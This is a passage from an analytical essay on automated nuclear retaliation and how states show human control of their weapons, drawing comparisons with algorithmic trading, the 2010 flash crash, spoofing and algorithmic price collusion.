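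In *Whither Skynet?*, O'Brien (2019) replied within weeks that an American dead hand "should remain a dead issue". In *Strangelove redux*, Field (2019) noted its "eerie similarities" to the Soviet system.

The weakest part of the proposal is its inference from short warning to automatic launch. Short warning is much less dangerous to a country whose submarines can retaliate later. Lowther and McGiffin objected that riding out an attack would mean accepting many American deaths and perhaps the loss of the leadership, but launching quickly would not save the people targeted by missiles already in flight. They argued more convincingly that surviving submarines would still need an order to launch. Delegated authority or a protected command post could address that without letting software decide whether an attack was real.

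A proposal is also a poor signal of resolve, since nobody has committed to anything. Foreign analysts could still have drawn conclusions from this one, because McGiffin taught at an Air Force institute and an official Air Force site carried the text. They could see that two specialists close to the American nuclear forces thought the command system might be too slow. That suggests fear more than aggression, although a Russian or Chinese reader might have paid more attention to the option of striking first. The proposal could also have weakened deterrence slightly by publicizing a vulnerability that the government had not admitted.

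### What would make an automatic response believable

North Korea's law is weak evidence of an automatic response, because a government with nothing except standing orders could have published the same words.

A test like the Soviet one in 1984 would be better evidence, particularly if North Korea announced that a missile had launched after a simulated loss of contact with Pyongyang. Keeping warheads on mobile launchers in peacetime would suggest that units could fire without help from the capital. Neither would rule out the possibility that an officer still has to turn a key before a launch. To do that, North Korea would have to show foreigners the link between its sensors and its launchers, which would also show them what to attack.

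Some evidence suggests that North Korea's retaliation may not be automatic. Han reports that the country's exercises demonstrate skill in authenticating nuclear orders. Units that practise checking an order presumably expect to receive one from a person.

An American claim of automatic retaliation is easier to check than North Korea's. The rules of succession are public, and under them a dead president's instructions do not bind the next one. A real move to automatic launch would also probably leave traces in budgets and congressional hearings. North Korea's secrecy makes its claim harder to confirm or dismiss. Greater Seoul, home to about half of South Korea's population, is close to the border, so even a small chance that North Korean officers would fire may be enough to discourage an attack on Kim.

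## Automated trading and pricing: evidence from markets

Programs that trade shares or set shop prices respond to rivals many times a day. Exchanges record orders to the millisecond, so researchers can compare what one side inferred about another with what the other was doing. By contrast, North Korea has never had to show whether its retaliation is automatic, and no other government has let a rival watch an automated nuclear response at work. Only money is at stake in markets, but traders, like governments, want to know how far a rival will go, what it wants and whether it will stop.

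### What a series of orders reveals

On an electronic exchange, an offer to buy or sell at a stated price waits in an order book until somebody accepts it or its owner cancels it. Other traders see the price and quantity, but usually not who made the offer. A pension fund that tried to buy $2 million of one company's shares at once would push up the price it pays, so its broker feeds the order into the market in small pieces. High-frequency traders, whose programs trade in fractions of a second and usually hold almost nothing at the end of the day, try to detect such an order before it is complete.

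Van Kervel and Menkveld (2019) found in *High-Frequency Trading around Large Institutional Orders* that high-frequency traders often detect large institutional orders, but slowly. According to the 2017 working-paper version, four institutional investors supplied data on 5,136 large orders in 30 Swedish stocks between January 2011 and March 2013. The average order had 156 trades over about four hours. At the end of each day, the exchange named the firms behind every trade, so the researchers could also follow ten of the largest high-frequency firms.

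When an investor was buying, these firms at first sold to it, as dealers normally do. If the order was still running after about seven hours, they switched sides and bought alongside the investor, eventually building a position of about $300,000. They did not switch in comparison periods when the market behaved similarly but none of the four investors was trading. They bought most heavily alongside orders that moved the price permanently, which suggests they had identified investors who knew something about the company.

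An investor's orders are an index in Jervis's sense, meaning evidence that the investor gives off unintentionally. A single small purchase reveals almost nothing, because an informed or uninformed buyer could make it. Continued buying reveals more, because a buyer without special information has less reason to keep buying as the price rises.

After the switch, the investors' share of trading fell by about half, which suggests they noticed that the firms had detected them. Van Kervel and Menkveld think investors face a trade-off because buying quickly earns more from private information but makes the buyer easier to detect. Detection seems to be expensive, since a one-standard-deviation rise in trading alongside the investor was associated with $4,480 in extra costs, compared with an average of $4,294 per order. These findings don't prove cause and effect, and an investor who thought the price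 had risen far enough would also slow down. Only about 500 purchases and 200 sales lasted long enough for the switch to appear clearly.

### Orders meant to be cancelled

False orders can mislead traders who learn from the order book. *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2025) describes *spoofing* as placing large orders on one side of the book to trigger trades on the other. A spoofer who wants to buy cheaply places large sell orders. Other traders see heavy supply and lower their prices. The spoofer then buys from them and cancels the sell orders. In a variant called *layering*, the spoofer spreads false orders over several price levels.

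Traders can know about spoofing and still be misled by it. Suppose a genuine large sell order usually comes before a five-cent fall in the price, and one large order in ten is false. A trader who can't tell them apart should expect a fall of 4.5 cents, so a false order works almost as well as a real one. If nine in ten were false, the expected fall would be half a cent and spoofing would hardly be profitable. Too many spoofers therefore make spoofing unprofitable, but a few can continue while most orders are genuine. *Spoofing in Equilibrium* (Williams, 2022) presents a model in which spoofing persists, makes prices slower to reflect information and widens the gap between buying and selling prices. The model predicts that spoofing will be most common where a moderate number of traders are well informed.

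A false order is risky because somebody may accept it before the spoofer cancels it. An order closer to the current market price should look more convincing, but it is also more likely to be accepted.

Navinder Sarao, who traded from London, placed his orders where they were less likely to be filled. His program kept four to six very large sell orders at least three or four price steps above the best offer and moved them whenever the market moved. *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), a statement from the American regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reports that he admitted manipulating prices on at least 12 days. The court ordered him to pay more than $38 million. He also pleaded guilty to criminal charges, and in January 2020 a judge spared him prison. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 'flash crash'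 gets no jail for spoofing* (2020), he had helped prosecutors build cases against other traders.

Sarao meant to deceive, but an algorithm can produce the same pattern without anyone intending it. Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas (2024), in *Spoofing and Manipulating*, worked out when a learning program will discover a sequence of orders that moves the price in its favour, even though no single order is manipulative. They concluded that conditions on Nasdaq are conducive to such learning. A rival who correctly saw that the pattern was misleading could still easily be wrong about what the program's owner wanted.

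### Announcing a trade in advance

A trader with no private information can announce its orders in advance instead of hiding them, a practice called *sunshine trading*. *Sunshine Trading and Financial Market Equilibrium* (Admati and Pfleiderer, 1991) showed that announcing an order can identify it as not based on private information, which typically makes it cheaper to carry out. The announcement also gives others time to prepare to take the other side of the trade.

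A simple case shows why others might believe the announcement. A fund needs cash and wants to sell shares that trade at $100. Another seller has learned of bad news that will become public tomorrow morning and lower the price by $5. If buyers can't tell the two apart and think them equally likely, they will pay no more than $97.50. But the fund can announce today that it will sell tomorrow afternoon. The delay is a costly signal because the fund only has to wait a day for its cash, whereas the other seller would lose the whole advantage.

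Announcements can harm traders who don't make them. Once the funds that need cash have announced their sales, a seller who stays silent looks more likely to have private information. Admati and Pfleiderer found that announcements could either help or harm other traders.

Announcing trades in advance is also risky, because rivals who know that a fund must buy can buy first and sell to it at a higher price. Bessembinder, Carrion and colleagues (2016) looked for this behavior in *Liquidity, Resiliency and Market Quality around Predictable Trades*. They studied a large American fund that tracks the price of oil by holding futures, which are contracts to buy or sell later at a price fixed now. Every month the fund has to sell expiring contracts and buy later ones, on dates it publishes in advance. On those days, more traders than usual offered to take the other side, and the gap between buying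 and selling prices was narrower. The study found little sign that traders were systematically exploiting the fund.

The oil fund is an encouraging precedent for a state that wants to publish the rule behind an automated response, but the fund had two advantages that a state with a single hostile neighbour lacks. Anyone could check every month that the fund had followed its rule, and many competing traders were ready to profit by helping it.

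### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of leading American companies fell about 1,000 points in minutes and then recovered almost completely. A large seller that hadn't announced its plans helped to cause the swing.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share trading, investigated with the CFTC. Their findings of 30 September 2010, part of the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, begin with the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of American shares. Investors were already nervous that a European government might default on its debts. By early afternoon on 6 May, waiting orders to buy the E-mini had dropped from $6 billion to about $2.65 billion, according to *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, FOW's trade-press account of the findings.

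| Eastern time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2.32 p.m. | A mutual fund company's program starts selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2.41–2.44 | High-frequency traders, who have built up about 3,300 contracts, sell about 2,000 of them, and the price falls about 3% |
| 2.45.13–2.45.27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings, and the price falls another 1.7% |
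| 2.45.28 | The exchange automatically pauses trading in the E-mini for five seconds |
| 2.45.33 | Trading resumes, and the price soon starts to recover |
| 2.51 | The program stops selling |

The company, which press reports identified as Waddell & Reed, wanted to protect shares it owned against a fall in the market. It had made a sale of similar size within the previous year, but that sale used people as well as a program and took more than five hours. This time the program's only rule was to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

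#### How the sale fed on itself

The rule was based on high volume being a sign that many people wanted to buy. It usually is, but volume also rises when traders pass unwanted contracts to each other. Suppose everyone else trades 10,000 contracts a minute for their own reasons, and each contract the program sells changes hands *n* times before reaching someone who wants to keep it. If the volume in one minute is *V*, the program sells 0.09*V* contracts in the next, and the total volume becomes 10,000 + 0.09*nV*.

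| Times each contract changes hands | Volume settles at | Program sells per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,989 | 989 |
| 5 | 18,182 | 1,636 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 9,000 |
| 12 | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

The program would sell nine times as fast in the third row as in the first, even though the number of lasting buyers was the same. In the real market, the program sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the pause, or about 2,700 a minute, and most of the rest in the six minutes after the pause.

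The high-frequency traders were also operating normally when prices fell on 6 May. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), in *The Flash Crash*, sorted more than 15,000 trading accounts by how much they traded and how quickly they got rid of what they bought. The 16 most active dealers, classed as high-frequency traders, never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them on any of the four days studied. On 6 May they bought, held briefly and sold as they had all week, and the way their holdings moved with the price did not significantly change. Slower dealers behaved differently from usual, but their holdings never exceeded 1,500 contracts, so they could not have absorbed the sale.

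Each firm could therefore have truthfully told a rival that its own system was under control. The danger came from how the systems interacted, so a rival could not have found it by inspecting any one system.

Many traders then took the falling price as a sign of bad news. Some firms' systems had shut down automatically, leaving their staff to decide whether the prices were real. Several firms told investigators that seeing so many kinds of securities fall together made them fear a "cataclysmic event" they had not yet heard about. Some widened the gap between their buying and selling prices, and others stopped buying. That was prudent for each firm, but because many did it at once, some shares had no serious buyers left. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from $39.98 to one cent in three minutes and were back at $39.51 a minute later.

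Investigators found no evidence that the original seller had bad news. But its orders looked the same as those of a seller who did, and the speed of the sale made bad news seem more likely. If the company had announced a $4.1 billion hedge that morning, other traders would have had a harmless explanation to consider, though some might have sold ahead of it.

#### Did a spoofer cause it?

Sarao was spoofing the same contract that afternoon. His layering program ran for more than four hours and made over 81,000 changes to its orders, but only 81 contracts traded. At their largest, the orders were worth over $200 million, and they made up 20–29% of all sell orders in the book. He admitted they had contributed to an extreme imbalance between sellers and buyers, and the CFTC connects this imbalance to the crash.

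Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction*, thought it highly unlikely that Sarao caused the crash. They examined every message in the order book and found that sell orders as far from the market price as his had little or no relationship with later price movements. Sarao also cancelled the orders at 2.40, about two minutes before the steepest fall began, which weakens the government's case. On this view, the fund's sale and the nervous market are enough to explain the crash.

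His guilty plea establishes what he was trying to do, but not how much effect he had. Aldrich and colleagues concede that they can't exclude the possibility that some programs tracked distant orders and withdrew because of them. Determining how a false signal affected the market would require knowing which signals each program used, and the firms keep that secret. Investigators of this crash still disagreed about its cause nearly six years later, even though they had data that no historian of a nuclear crisis could hope for.

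#### The five-second pause

The exchange's pause was also an automated response, but it applied to the whole market. Many traders leave instructions to sell if the price falls to a certain level. One such sale can push the price down to the level that triggers the next. The exchange's computer checks for this chain reaction, and if it would move the E-mini more than 6 index points, the computer stops all trades for five seconds. Traders can still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause. The exchange then holds an auction to set the reopening price.

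When trading paused, there were buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number that morning. Five seconds was too short for a person to find out what was wrong, but long enough for programs and alert traders to place orders while the price was not moving. The fund's program kept selling for more than five minutes afterwards while the price rose, so the market could recover without the seller stopping, once enough buyers returned.

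Regulators credited the pause with helping, and the timing supports them. Aldrich and colleagues point to another possible cause. Since the crash began, reports of trades in a large fund that tracks the same index had been reaching the market later and later. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports began to carry a label marking them as late, and the recovery began immediately afterwards. Traders may have returned because they now knew which prices were stale. The pause could still have been necessary for their return, so the two explanations are compatible.

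If the labels mattered, better information about the other side's actions helped end the crash, and the delay alone might not have been enough. This finding is preliminary.

### Prices that answer a rival's cut

Automated responses worsened the fall in prices during the flash crash. In shops and petrol stations, they can prevent price cuts, because rivals have less reason to cut prices when a seller's program responds quickly.

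Suppose a retailer sells 100 packs of allergy pills a week at $10 and pays $6 for each, earning $400. It considers a one-week sale at $9. If its rival does nothing, the retailer will sell 150 packs and earn $450. If the rival matches the new price at once, the retailer will sell only 105 and earn $315. The sale is worthwhile only if the rival takes more than about four and a half days to respond. If the rival uses a program that checks prices every hour and matches any cut, the retailer would earn about $85 less by holding the sale, so it keeps its price at $10.

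*Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2023) uses hourly prices for allergy medicines from five large online retailers in the United States. The retailers with the fastest pricing technology charged the least for the same products. A retailer that updated its prices daily charged about 10% more than they did, and those that updated weekly charged about 30% more.

Brown and MacKay's model suggests that customers pay higher prices when one firm's pricing algorithm is faster than its rival's. The slow firm knows that the fast one will respond to its price, so it sets a higher price than it would if both had to choose at the same time. The fast firm then sets a price slightly below that, but still higher than it would have set if both had chosen at once. In an invented example, each firm has no costs and sells 100 units, minus twice its own price, plus its rival's price. Both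 firms would charge about 33.3 if they chose at the same time, but when the fast firm can respond, the slow firm charges about 35.7 and the fast firm about 33.9.

| How the firms set prices | Slow firm's price and profit | Fast firm's price and profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both at the same time | 33.3 and 2,222 | 33.3 and 2,222 |
| Slow firm first, then fast firm | 35.7 and 2,232 | 33.9 and 2,302 |
| Both together, as a cartel | 50 and 2,500 | 50 and 2,500 |

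Both firms gain from the difference in speed, without any agreement and without punishing each other. The fast firm only chooses its most profitable price each time. A rival whose price cuts always bring an immediate cut in return could easily mistake this for retaliation, although the fast firm's program contains no concept of retaliation. The mistake makes no difference to deterring price cuts, but it would matter to a rival trying to judge what else the fast firm might do.

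#### German petrol stations

In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied whether such programs affect competition. German law requires petrol stations to report every price change to a public database, which covers more than 16,000 stations. Pricing software that could learn from its results became widely available there in 2017, but nobody published a list of the stations that bought it. The researchers therefore treated a station as an adopter if at least two of three measures changed suddenly at about the same time: how often it changed prices, by how much, and how quickly it responded to a competitor.

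Stations that buy software may differ from others in ways that also affect their profits. The researchers therefore used decisions made at each petrol brand's headquarters, which could push a station towards the software for reasons unrelated to local conditions.

In the 2020 working-paper version, adopting the software raised a station's margin, the difference between its selling price and its wholesale cost, by about 9% on average. Margins did not rise at stations with no local competitor, so the software was not simply better at finding what drivers would pay. Where two stations competed, margins rose by 28% if both had adopted the software and did not change if only one had.

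Margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software. That delay fits the idea that the programs gradually learned not to undercut each other, since a program written to match prices would have had its effect straight away. But the evidence for why margins rose is weaker than the evidence that they did. The researchers did not see the code, and they inferred which stations had it from the behaviour they were studying. Two stations could also have bought the software from the same supplier, whose advice or settings might have kept them from competing.

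#### Learning to punish

Researchers can look inside a program when they build it themselves, as Dou, Goldstein and Ji did in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*. They simulated a market in which a few programs had private information about an asset's value. A program that trades heavily on its information earns more immediately, but it moves the price and spoils the opportunity for everyone. The programs would all earn more if they all traded less heavily.

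The programs used reinforcement learning, trying different actions, recording the profits and gradually favouring what had worked. They could see the market price but could not communicate or see each other's orders. Even so, they came to trade with restraint and earned more than traders should when they compete. Dou, Goldstein and Ji found two reasons for this.

When there was little random trading by others, the programs learned a strategy, which nobody had programmed, for deterring each other from trading too heavily. If the price suggested that one of them had done so, the others traded heavily too, which made the deviation unprofitable. Later they returned to trading gently.

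Punishing suspicious prices could not work when there was a lot of random trading, because a strange price was then weak evidence of cheating. Suppose a program cheats in 5% of rounds and cheating produces a suspicious price 90% of the time. If innocent rounds produce one 10% of the time, a suspicious price means a 32% chance that somebody cheated. If innocent rounds produce one 40% of the time, the chance is only 11%, and nearly nine in ten punishments would hit innocent programs. The simulated programs still traded gently, because heavy trading had sometimes gone badly by chance early on and they had stopped trying it. The researchers called the punishment mechanism "artificial intelligence" and this learned avoidance "artificial stupidity".

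An observer who saw only the calm market could not tell which mechanism was at work. A newcomer that traded heavily would provoke a response under the first mechanism, but probably not under the second. The only reliable way to find out from outside is to trade heavily and see what happens. A state facing a rival's automated launch system must also either guess how the system would respond or provoke it, and provoking it is too dangerous.

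### Where the comparison with nuclear weapons fails

Markets provide better evidence of how automated systems fail together than of how they restrain each other. One bad interaction is enough to cause a failure, while the restraint in these studies took many rounds to develop.

A program that changes a petrol station's price five times a day gets about 1,800 chances a year to observe how a competitor reacts, and the German programs apparently needed about a year. Two governments with automated launch systems would have to get their systems' responses right without this practice. They could run simulations, but a simulated opponent does only what its designers expected or what it learned in an artificial setting.

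Repetition also gives a seller a reason to carry out its threats. Matching a price cut may lose money today, but it discourages the next cut, so the threat is believable even if a person makes the decision. After a nuclear exchange, a government would have little left to protect by showing that it keeps its word. Automation in markets mainly speeds up responses, whereas the case for an automated nuclear response depends on the machine retaliating when its owner might refuse to.

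Exchanges can often reverse mistaken trades. After the flash crash, they cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from their pre-crash levels. But many people who had sold at smaller, still costly discounts got nothing back. Traders also told regulators that not knowing which trades would stand had made them less willing to buy during the crash. So being able to undo some mistakes calms people only if they know the rules beforehand. States could not undo a warhead strike, but they might be able to reverse earlier steps, such as an alert or a cyberattack on communications.

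Rival firms can see each other's prices, and after enough responses they can estimate the rule that produces them. German petrol stations could do this partly because the law put every price in a public database meant to help drivers find cheap petrol. A nuclear trigger is secret and ideally never produces a response, so rival states would have less to learn from than the simulated traders in the noisy market, who saw a new price every round. As with commitments that a rival observes imperfectly, the trigger's effect depends on whether rivals have good enough evidence to act on, and they might have almost none.

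The exchange's authority over every trader is probably the hardest thing for states to reproduce. When E-mini trading stopped, it stopped for everyone, so no trader gave up an advantage or looked weak by waiting. A government that switched off its own system for five minutes in a crisis would have to trust its rival not to exploit the pause. Within weeks of the crash, the SEC and the exchanges introduced automatic five-minute halts for any large company whose shares moved by 10% in five minutes. They could impose this remedy on firms that had not agreed about what went wrong, whereas governments would first have to negotiate one.

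The harm a single error does also determines how much anyone can learn about control. A trading firm might accept a program that makes one error in 1,000 trades and loses $10,000 on it, as long as the other 999 trades earn $50 each, because the program still makes about $40 a trade on average. At 10,000 trades a day, the firm would see around ten errors on the first day and could measure the error rate, and competitors might notice the errors too. A launch system that made an error in one of every 1,000 serious alarms, and faced ten such alarms a year, would run for a century on average before its first error.

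## How states can show that people still control their weapons

If a launch system makes only one error in a century, rivals have almost no record to judge it by. Governments that want to show that people still control their nuclear weapons have therefore relied mostly on promises.

### The promises so far

In mid-2021 Chris McGuire, then at the White House, suggested that the United States promise not to let AI make nuclear decisions. He recalls in ChinaTalk's podcast transcript *Nukes and AI* that defence officials found the idea weird. The promise slipped into the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review almost because those officials had bigger worries, and three other promises followed.

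| Promise | Date | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review | Sent to Congress in March 2022, published in October | To "maintain a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decisions to start and end nuclear use |
| Joint paper by France, the United Kingdom and the United States | 29 July 2022 | To keep "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" a government's decisions on nuclear use |
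| Presidents Biden and Xi | 16 November 2024 | To "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" |
| Section 1638 of the US defence act for fiscal 2025 | December 2024 | Calls for a human in the loop for nuclear decisions (paraphrase) |

The second promise comes from *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), by France, the United Kingdom and the United States. The paraphrase of the American law comes from Singer's *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026).

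The Chinese-American promise is the narrowest of the four. It covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not "informing" that decision, such as judging whether an alarm is real. Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control in Biden's National Security Council, told ChinaTalk that American officials spent a couple of years seeking it. He considers it a win that both governments' accounts of a meeting included the same sentence, but he would not call this an agreement. The two countries have not held formal talks that could fill in the details. Their last meeting on nuclear arms control was in November 2023, a year before the promise, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

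Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea made none of these promises. Russia and China did sign on to a joint statement of 3 January 2022 by the P5, the five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises. Each country said it would strengthen its measures against unauthorised or unintended use of nuclear weapons. This is different from promising human control, since a government can authorise a machine to launch.

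### The votes at the United Nations

The UN General Assembly's resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, adopted on 1 December 2025, demands human control and oversight of nuclear command systems until countries have eliminated nuclear weapons. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish doctrines ruling out systems that "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use, and to tell international forums how they put this into practice.

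The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. According to the United Nations, those against were Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* points out that no nuclear-armed state voted in favour. China, India and Pakistan must therefore have abstained. An earlier committee vote, on 6 November, was 115 to 8, also with 44 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

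France, the United Kingdom and the United States opposed a demand that closely resembled their own promise. The resolution goes further, because it covers whole command systems rather than "critical" actions and asks governments to disclose how they comply. Still, their votes are a reason to be cautious about treating Russia's vote as evidence that it has an automatic launch mode. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that a state has such a mode. If half of the states with one would refuse to promise human control, and only a tenth of those without one would, a refusal raises the chance to 68%. But if 40% of the states without one would also refuse, because they dislike the text or its sponsors, the chance rises only to 35%.

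Diplomacy in late 2026 has not visibly changed Russia's position. P5 officials met in New York in the week of 5 October, but the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026) reports that none of the five governments had publicly described the outcome. On 18 November, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's nuclear moment* (2026) proposed that the three presidents promise "meaningful human control over nuclear-use decisions" when they met in Shenzhen the next day. The presidents agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The Arms Control Association's account mentions no promise of human control and says the joint statement set out no steps for managing nuclear risks.

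At a UN conference on 4 December, the 75 countries that have joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on all nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. All nine of those states boycotted the conference, as 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026) reports.

### Why the promises are hard to check

Singer thinks Biden and Xi easily agreed that people should control the decision to launch because neither would have handed it to a machine. Political leaders rarely doubt their own judgement, and China's command rules reserve the authority to launch for one man. If that is right, the two leaders gave up almost nothing by making the promise, and a rival learned little from it. Not everyone near power has shared their reluctance, however. In 1985 a Soviet official complained that a fully automated system was getting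 too little attention.

Singer also cites better evidence than China's promise. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the Chinese military published found none for systems to make nuclear decisions. These documents are an index in Jervis's sense, since the military wrote them to buy things, not to reassure foreigners. But a military that wanted such a system might well keep the request secret.

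To check a promise of human control directly, a rival would have to know how the other side uses AI in its forces, which Vaddi calls a well-kept secret. A rival can count ships and warheads, but it can't photograph software, and the code an inspector reads could be replaced days later.

A government could also break its promise in a minute after keeping it for decades. Podvig presumes that Soviet leaders would have switched to automatic mode by issuing the preliminary command when a crisis began. An inspector visiting on an ordinary day would have correctly found that the procedure needed officers, but would not have learned how the system would work in a crisis.

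Even a person who is always present may do little to prevent a mistaken launch. Suppose a warning system wrongly recommends a launch once in every 1,000 alarms. An officer who rejects 2% of the wrong recommendations reduces the error rate to about one in 1,020, while one who rejects 90% reduces it to one in 10,000. A country with either officer could truthfully say that it has a human in the loop.

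A government could test whether people still control its weapons by slipping false alarms into exercises and counting how often officers refused to act on them. Publishing the results would be far more informative than a promise of human control, although officers may behave differently when they suspect an exercise. But few governments would want to publish a high refusal rate, because it could also make a rival wonder whether the same officers would refuse to retaliate after a real attack.

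### Where the machine matters most

The promises mainly cover the moment of launch, but Podvig worries about automation in the assessment of early-warning data. He points out that both the United States and Russia have already automated this step, and that keeping people in it may not matter if they act automatically.

During the American false alarms of 1980, officers saw a simple number on a screen and could telephone a warning centre. In *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, Podvig asks what would happen if the screen showed an assessment by a sophisticated AI program. Calling the centre might not resolve the question, because the people there might not know how the program had reached its conclusion either. The officers' checklist also had no option for saying that they didn't trust the machine, and they apparently didn't feel free to add one. Podvig suggests that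 such an option might have helped.

AI is already in use near this stage. In March 2026 the commander of American nuclear forces said that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to his command's mission because they help it interpret large amounts of data. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), a speech by its director, Daryl Kimball, quotes the remark and warns that the speed AI adds may endanger human oversight. But McGuire told ChinaTalk that keeping AI out of nuclear command altogether would be "profoundly wrong", because AI could greatly improve early warning. Vaddi adds that faster analysis might give a president a few more minutes to think.

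A better warning program would produce fewer false alarms, so officers would have less practice at doubting it. A rival needs to know whether those officers can still see the raw data from the satellites and radars, and whether a second system with separate software has to confirm the program's warnings.

The American wording leaves another gap because it covers decisions to "initiate and terminate" nuclear use but not those made in between. McGuire says that after the first nuclear weapons are launched, AI might make many decisions, potentially including whether to use more. Vaddi imagines a president approving a general plan to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces, after which autonomous weapons already in the region would find the targets themselves. He stresses that no American nuclear weapon has this kind of autonomy now. A foreign government could still reasonably ask whether one human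 approval at the start would satisfy the promise.

### What a rival can observe

States have also tried to show restraint by changing how they keep their weapons, or by telling each other more about them. These steps can leave more time for a person to make the launch decision, or make a mistake less likely, but none of them proves that a person makes the decision.

| Measure | What a rival can observe | Time needed to undo it |
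|---|---|---|
| Promise of human control | The words | Moments |
| Detargeting missiles | Nothing | Seconds or minutes |
| Taking bombers off alert | Aircraft leaving the alert areas beside runways | Hours to days |
| Storing warheads away from missiles | Depots and convoys, and the missiles themselves if inspectors may open them | Hours for a few missiles, weeks for hundreds |
| Notifying launches | Whether each launch matches a notice | The sender can stop at any time |
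| Hotline | Whether anybody answers | Moments |
| Sharing warning data | Whether the data match one's own sensors | Moments |

#### Detargeting

In January 1994 Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed that by the end of May neither country would keep its strategic missiles aimed at the other. The United States aimed missiles that needed a target at the open ocean. This made them safer, because a missile launched by accident would probably hit water. It did not protect against a deliberate launch after a false alarm, since the crew would load the wartime targets first.

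Neither side could see what was in the other's guidance computers. In January 2022 the P5 repeated that their weapons were not aimed at anyone. Eight weeks later, after invading Ukraine, President Putin ordered Russia's nuclear forces onto a "special regime of combat duty". Western governments could not tell whether the missiles now had targets. That July France, the United Kingdom and the United States said they still did not target any other state's territory, and Russia could not check their claim either.

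#### The alert reductions of 1991

Since the 1950s, the United States had kept some of its bombers armed and ready to take off within minutes. On 27 September 1991, a month after a failed coup in Moscow, President George H. W. Bush announced that all of them would stand down and their weapons would go into storage. He also took 450 older land-based missiles off alert and withdrew most shorter-range nuclear weapons from overseas bases and ships. He asked the Soviet Union to respond in kind but did not wait for a treaty.

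The Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, responded on 5 October by announcing that Soviet bombers would stay off alert with their weapons in storage and that 503 land-based missiles would come off alert.

Each side gave up less than it seemed to. The 450 American missiles were due for retirement under a treaty signed that July, and the Soviet Union did not normally keep armed bombers waiting by the runway. The American bombers were the most informative part of the exchange because satellites could see them leave, and reloading them would take hours of visible work. But a missile off alert in a closed silo looks the same from space as one ready to fire.

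By Kydd's reasoning, Bush's step was weak evidence of good intentions, because the United States still had submarines at sea and risked little. Yet Gorbachev responded eight days later. Both leaders wanted fewer weapons on alert while the Soviet Union was breaking up, so each needed only a reason to think the other would act too.

#### Storing warheads separately

A state that keeps its warheads in a depot cannot launch them within minutes, whatever a computer recommends. China long kept most of its warheads apart from its missiles, but its new silos and its interest in launching on warning suggest that this is changing.

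Verification requires inspectors, because a missile with a warhead and one without look alike from outside. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range weapons, let each side choose one of the other's missiles and count the warheads on it. Counting warheads was much easier than checking software, but the inspections stopped in 2020 and never resumed, and the treaty expired in early 2026.

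#### Notifications, hotlines and shared data

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1988 to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches, including the launch area and the intended impact area. The receiving side can compare every notice with what its own satellites detect, so the sender builds a track record. An attacker could announce a test as cover for a strike, but notice of one missile could not disguise the launch of hundreds. Russia and China have a similar agreement. The United States and China do not, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative proposes that they negotiate one. A notice also has to reach the radar operators, and Norway's probably did not in 1995.

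Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly messages travelled between them. A hotline lets a leader explain an accident at once, but an attacker would offer the same explanation. A call is more useful when the caller can add evidence the other side can check, such as the track of a stray missile. The other side also has to answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

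Sharing warning data addresses the stage that worries Podvig. In June 2000 Clinton and Putin agreed to open a centre in Moscow where American and Russian officers would exchange data on missile launches, but it never opened.

How much such a centre could help depends on how hard its data are to fake. Suppose an alarm during a crisis leads Russian officers to put the chance of an American attack at 49%. Suppose also that the United States would certainly deny an attack if it had launched nothing, and would do so 95% of the time if it had attacked. A denial would lower the officers' estimate only to 48%. If they could instead watch a live feed from American sensors that an attacker had only a 10% chance of faking convincingly, seeing no launches on it would lower their estimate from 49% to about 9%.

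### Does lower alert invite attack?

The main objection to taking weapons off alert is that it gives an enemy an easier target. A second objection is that both sides may race to re-arm in a crisis, when being slower would be most dangerous.

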